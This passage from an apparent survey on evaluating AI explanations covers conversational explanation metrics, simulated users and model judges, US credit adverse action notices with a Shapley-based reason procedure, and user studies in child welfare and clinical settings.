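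In one of their scenarios, a student gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times, and an AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation each time. Someone who rated the three explanations separately would have to give them equal scores, even though the third is clearly worse because the first two had already failed. An evaluator could measure this by counting how often a system repeats an explanation after the user has shown that it didn't work. This wouldn't require asking anyone about tone or empathy.

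Suppose a travel assistant recommends a family-friendly park and explains that the user had mentioned travelling with a child. The explanation feels personal, but the user can't tell whether the remark about the child influenced the recommendation or whether the assistant found a justification afterwards. Evaluators should therefore test separately whether explanations that cite the conversation's history are faithful. They could delete the remark from the earlier turns, run the assistant again several times, and see whether the recommendation changes. Researchers use the same kind of test on written explanations, but here the input being changed is the conversation's history.

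Mathur and Desai also propose measuring qualities such as likeability and perceived responsiveness, which may well determine whether people keep using a system. But in the experiment by He and colleagues, the most flexible conversation produced the most misplaced agreement, so a high score for responsiveness should not count as evidence of a good explanation.

### Scoring an answer and scoring a conversation

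Most of the metrics for single explanations have some use in a dialogue, but several need a different version for the whole conversation.

| Measure | For one answer | For the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | Run the model and compare | Share of conversations with no false answer |
| Whether a stated change works | Enter the changed record | Also try combinations the user didn't ask about |
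| Stability | Reword the question | Ask again later and look for contradictions |
| Length | Count the words | Count the turns and minutes |
| Sufficiency | Rarely suitable, since one answer seldom claims to give every reason | Treat the transcript as the explanation |
| Omitted influences | Unfair if the user asked about something else | Check whether any answer mentioned them |
| Prediction of new cases | Possible, but misses what answers imply together | Test the user before and after |

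For the last row, a simple measure is

gain = (after − before) with the dialogue − (after − before) in the comparison group

where "before" and "after" are the shares of correct predictions. Subtracting the comparison group's improvement removes the effect of practice. If Zhang and colleagues' task counts as a test of understanding, the gain for EMCEE is (67 − 46) − (47 − 45) = 19 percentage points. The new cases should include combinations that the conversation did not cover, such as high blood pressure together with high cholesterol, since those are where true answers are most likely to have left a false impression.

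Zhang and colleagues also measured word overlap with a human expert's reply. This measure doesn't belong in the table, because answers with opposite meanings can share almost all their words.

### Simulated users and model judges

Experiments with people are slow, so developers would like language models to play the user, grade the answers, or both. Simulated users are good at wording questions in many different ways, which helps developers find requests that a system misunderstands. Nguyen and colleagues had people check their GPT-5.1 conversations, and the checkers found them mostly realistic.

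A simulated conversation can be realistic but still unusually good. These conversations lasted 12 to 24 turns, and some covered every function by design, whereas people in the experiment on computer-generated plans often stopped after one question. A simulated user that asks about everything will rarely end up with the partial understanding that misleads our doctor. Hong and Roth also found that explanations that greatly improve a language model's predictions may barely improve a person's, so a simulated user can't show whether people understand more.

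The evidence for model judges is weaker than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues' judge agreed with a human annotator on about 90% of decisions about whether an answer matched the function's output. But the human had marked more than 91% of the answers as faithful, so a judge that approved every answer would have agreed just as often. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show whether the judge can spot false answers, while kappa or the share of false answers it caught would.

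The judge and the system it graded were also both based on Llama 3.1, so they may be prone to the same mistakes. Before relying on such a judge, a developer could plant known errors in correct answers, such as a reversed sign or the wrong patient's age, and count how many the judge finds. This test is harder to build for conversations like the one about blood pressure and cholesterol, which contain no false answers.

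## Explanations in use: credit notices, child welfare and clinics

Participants in experiments rarely have much to lose. Outside the laboratory, an AI system's output can affect whether someone gets a loan or whether the authorities investigate a family, but there is little evidence of what explanations achieve in these settings. For US lending, the law and one bank's proposed method are public, but we can't learn from either whether applicants understand the reasons or benefit from them. In child welfare, researchers have studied deployed systems, but these gave workers a score with little explanation. Medicine has dozens of user studies, mostly of prototypes.

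### What a lender must tell an applicant

A US lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice that gives the principal reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. This duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The details are in Regulation B, a rule for which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors the system scored and must include every principal reason, even one with no obvious link to creditworthiness, such as the age of the applicant's car. The rule sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

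These requirements concern faithfulness. The rule requires much less for comprehension, because a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". Most people could guess the direction in that case, but an applicant who reads "age of automobile" can't tell whether the car was too old or too new.

The CFPB accepts various methods for choosing the reasons and describes two. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, or with the average among all applicants, and cite the factors with the largest shortfalls. The two methods can produce different results. Suppose an applicant's credit history is 15 points below the average for people who just qualified and 30 below the average for all applicants, while their use of existing credit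 is 20 below the first average and 25 below the second. A lender using the first method would list use of credit first, while a lender using the second would list credit history first.

Notices are harder to test when a person takes part in the decision. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons in the notice must come from the employee's assessment. An evaluator can rerun a model on an altered application, but an employee who has already seen the original cannot assess the altered version afresh.

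### Which guidance still stands

In 2022, the CFPB issued a circular stating that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist in the agency's sample forms if the listed reasons did not accurately identify the real ones. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page.

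Changes to Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary. The new rule removed the "effects test" for policies that have discriminatory effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special-purpose credit programs. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, lists changes in the same three areas. The notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic remain, as Shanklin and colleagues note. Lenders who use AI must therefore still give accurate reasons, although the guidance that spelled this out for AI is gone. Ticking an inaccurate reason on the sample form would presumably still break the rule, since the accuracy requirement never depended on the circulars.

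### How a bank's procedure picks the reasons

Nair and other researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for getting these reasons from a machine learning model, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues use it as their case study. It works as follows:

1. The lender groups related inputs into factors that it can name in a notice, such as "credit history".
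2. It chooses an approved reference profile to compare the applicant with.
3. Starting from the reference, it switches the factors one at a time to the applicant's values and records how much each switch raises the predicted risk. It averages the results over every possible order.
4. The factors with the largest averages become the reasons, up to a number set in advance.

If p is the predicted probability of default, the procedure measures risk as s = log[p/(1 − p)]. The contribution of a factor g is then

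contribution of g = average over all orders of [ s(after switching g) − s(before switching g) ]

These contributions are a type of Shapley value, and they add up to the difference in risk between the applicant and the reference. They form an attribution map, but the notice lists only the names of the top factors.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example where the procedure's choice is questionable. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's s by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, regardless of other factors.

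| Factor | Contribution | Fall in s if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Whichever of the two interacting factors switches second gets the full 4, so each averages 2. A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Suppose the applicant's s is 3.5 above the cut-off and the lender's figure for use of credit is wrong. Correcting that figure would get the loan approved, while correcting either of the listed factors alone would not, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check use of credit.

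Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone has the opposite problem. If the penalty of 4 applied when *either* credit history or use of credit was bad, an applicant with both problems would gain nothing by fixing only one. Both factors would therefore score zero, although together they account for 4.

### What the legal setting settles

Shanklin and colleagues ask whether the notice's purpose and rules justify each part of the procedure. They find good support for a reference profile close to the approval cut-off, because the notice explains why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving them, and is meant to help people see where they fell short. Nair's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on each input. With that reference, a notice could cite income as a reason for refusing someone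 whose income was typical of people who just qualified.

The legal case for using a reference near the cut-off is weaker than the practical one, because the CFPB's official interpretation also accepts comparison with all applicants. A lender could follow that interpretation and still use a reference far from the cut-off.

When factors interact, the credit setting doesn't determine whether to use shares of their joint effect or the effects of changing each factor alone. Dividing the joint effect avoids counting it twice, but the rule does not define principal reasons as those with the largest shares. The effects of single changes would often be more useful to applicants who want to find errors or improve their chances, but the either-or penalty shows why these effects can't simply replace the shares.

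Shanklin and colleagues also work out which test of faithfulness the procedure implies. An evaluator replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values. For a notice that names k factors, and a replaced group D, the score is

correlation between [ s(x) − s(x with D replaced) ] and [ number of named factors in D / k ]

With suitable weights on the groups, the procedure always selects the notice with the highest score. A lender that adopted this test would therefore find its own notices the best possible. The test could catch a programming error, but not a poor choice of reference or a poor way of dividing joint effects, because the test relies on the same choices as the procedure.

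This analysis of a proposed procedure includes no data on notices that applicants received, or on whether a notice led anyone to find an error.

### Understanding a reason and acting on it

A comprehension test does not measure whether applicants can act on the reason given for a credit refusal. Someone refused because of a short period of residence may understand the reason but can only wait. Someone who has never paid late can dispute a reason that cites late payments, even without understanding the model or knowing how much that reason counted. The first applicant would score well on the test and the second poorly.

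In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) identified 12 categories of information that people want in order to act. They interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers for an average of 72 minutes. The doctors imagined using an AI system to choose drug doses, and the teachers imagined using one to place students in courses. Each participant looked at a picture of an interface and described what they would do with it.

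| Theme | What people wanted to know |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | Which variables it used; what other inputs would lead to |
| How developers made the model | Its type and accuracy; the developers' assumptions about users; its data |
| The user's surroundings | What trusted sources advise; the qualifications of developers and other users; other users' experiences; who else has a part in the decision |
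| Accountability | How to get help; consequences for the user; consequences for others |

Only the first five categories concern the model or its construction, so even a perfect account of the model would leave out the other seven. One doctor wanted to see what medications cost to judge whether patients could afford them. A teacher wanted to know how soon after an error was reported there would be a new prediction, because a semester would be too long to wait. The category people mentioned most was trusted outside sources, such as medical guidelines and state teaching standards.

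The catalog also lists 60 actions: 13 within the AI system, 17 outside it, such as calling a pharmacist, and 30 "mental state actions", such as trusting the system more or understanding the model. Mental state actions made up 2,190 of the 2,660 actions the researchers counted, or 82%. People need to think before they act, but counting understanding as an action blurs the difference between understanding an explanation and acting on it, so an explanation could score well on actionability even if nobody did anything differently. Evaluators should report the three kinds of action separately.

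The interviews show what 14 people said they would do in an imagined situation. This makes the catalog a good source of hypotheses, but it doesn't show that providing the information leads people to take those actions.

### A child welfare score with little explanation

Mansi and colleagues illustrate the catalog with a deployed system that helps welfare workers identify children at risk. Using the catalog, the system's developers would state what they expect workers to do with the information, such as change a decision about which case to investigate, and check whether workers do it. If workers instead needed to consult colleagues, the developers could add information about how colleagues had decided similar cases. This is only a suggestion for how to use the catalog, because the researchers interviewed no welfare workers.

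One account of a child welfare system describes it as including explanations of its reasoning. The system appears to be the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, but other accounts give a different impression. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes how the tool condenses hundreds of pieces of administrative data into one risk score for hotline workers, who decide whether a call needs an investigation. According to research summarized in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the workers got minimal information about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable and played a collaborative "game" to learn more about it. The same research found that they overrode erroneous recommendations, which reduced racial bias in the decisions.

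*Better Together* (2025) reports a field experiment with a child protection tool. Teams saw a score from 1 to 20 for each child and knew the tool's inputs and what it predicted, but got no explicit explanation of why a score was high or low. They then discussed each case until they reached a unanimous decision. Because no team saw explanations, the experiment can't show whether explanations would have improved decisions. A study of that should compare the score with an explanation to the score alone.

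People can misread even a bare score. In this tool, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years, and a score of 20 meant 48%. Someone who took 15 out of 20 to mean a 75% chance would greatly overestimate the risk, although the screen showed the percentage in a corner.

### What clinical studies measure

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies in which a real model made the predictions and a reproducible method generated the explanations. In 58 of the studies, the explanations showed which features were important. Ten studies included rules, and ten used only text. The search took place in May 2024, so it missed most of the recent work on explanations from language models.

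| What researchers measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 |
| Trust | 30 or 31 (the review gives both) |
| Performance on the task | 23 |
| Confidence in a decision | 22 |
| Satisfaction | 11 |
| Whether the explanation gave all the model's causes | 3 |
| Willingness to hand over control | 2 |
| Whether the stated causes were correct about the model | 1 |

Of the 33 studies that measured understanding, 17 relied only on users' self-reports. Just two used questionnaires to test what users believed about how the system worked. Other experiments have found almost no correlation between self-rated understanding and correct predictions of a model's output, so most of these results are weak evidence of comprehension.

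Performance is a better measure of usefulness because researchers checked users' answers against the true ones. But the review defines performance as how well people do with the whole system, including its predictions. Unless a study also had a group that saw the predictions without explanations, an improvement could have come entirely from the predictions.

The low figure for control can also mislead. The review calls this category "reliance", but it separately counts studies of how often people agreed with the system or changed their minds, as "explanation power". More than two studies therefore looked at whether people followed advice.

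Many of the studies were small. Of the 41 purely quantitative ones, 21 had 16 or fewer participants. If half of 16 doctors answer a question correctly, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 28% to 72%. Most studies also tested a prototype at a single point in time. Doctors who have used a system for a year will have seen some of its mistakes, and may read its explanations differently or stop reading them. They are also responsible for real patients, and in one of the studies, clinicians worried about their liability if they followed the model and the patient had a bad outcome.

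### What researchers can learn from real use

Observation can reveal behaviour like the Allegheny workers' "game", which a one-hour experiment would probably miss. Records of real use can also show whether people keep opening explanations, which advice they override, and what happens when they appeal. If an applicant disputes a reason in a credit notice and the lender finds a mistake in its data, the notice has helped that person, which no questionnaire could establish.

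The number of appeals is much harder to interpret. A low number could mean that the lender makes few mistakes, or that its notices are too vague for anyone to find the mistakes. People who appeal may also be better informed than those who don't. In child welfare, harm to a child may never be discovered if workers decide not to investigate a call, so the records can't fully show how often workers were right to override a high score.

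A comparison group would help answer the question about notices. The CFPB allows both "length of residence" and "too short a period of residence", so a lender could randomly assign applicants wordings like these and count how many in each group corrected an error or later got credit. If 2% corrected an error with one wording and 3% with the other, the lender would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large lender could plausibly reach that number, although the healthcare studies averaged 34.5 participants. The result would show which notice was more useful but not which was more faithful, since an inaccurate reason can also prompt someone to check their credit report and find a mistake.
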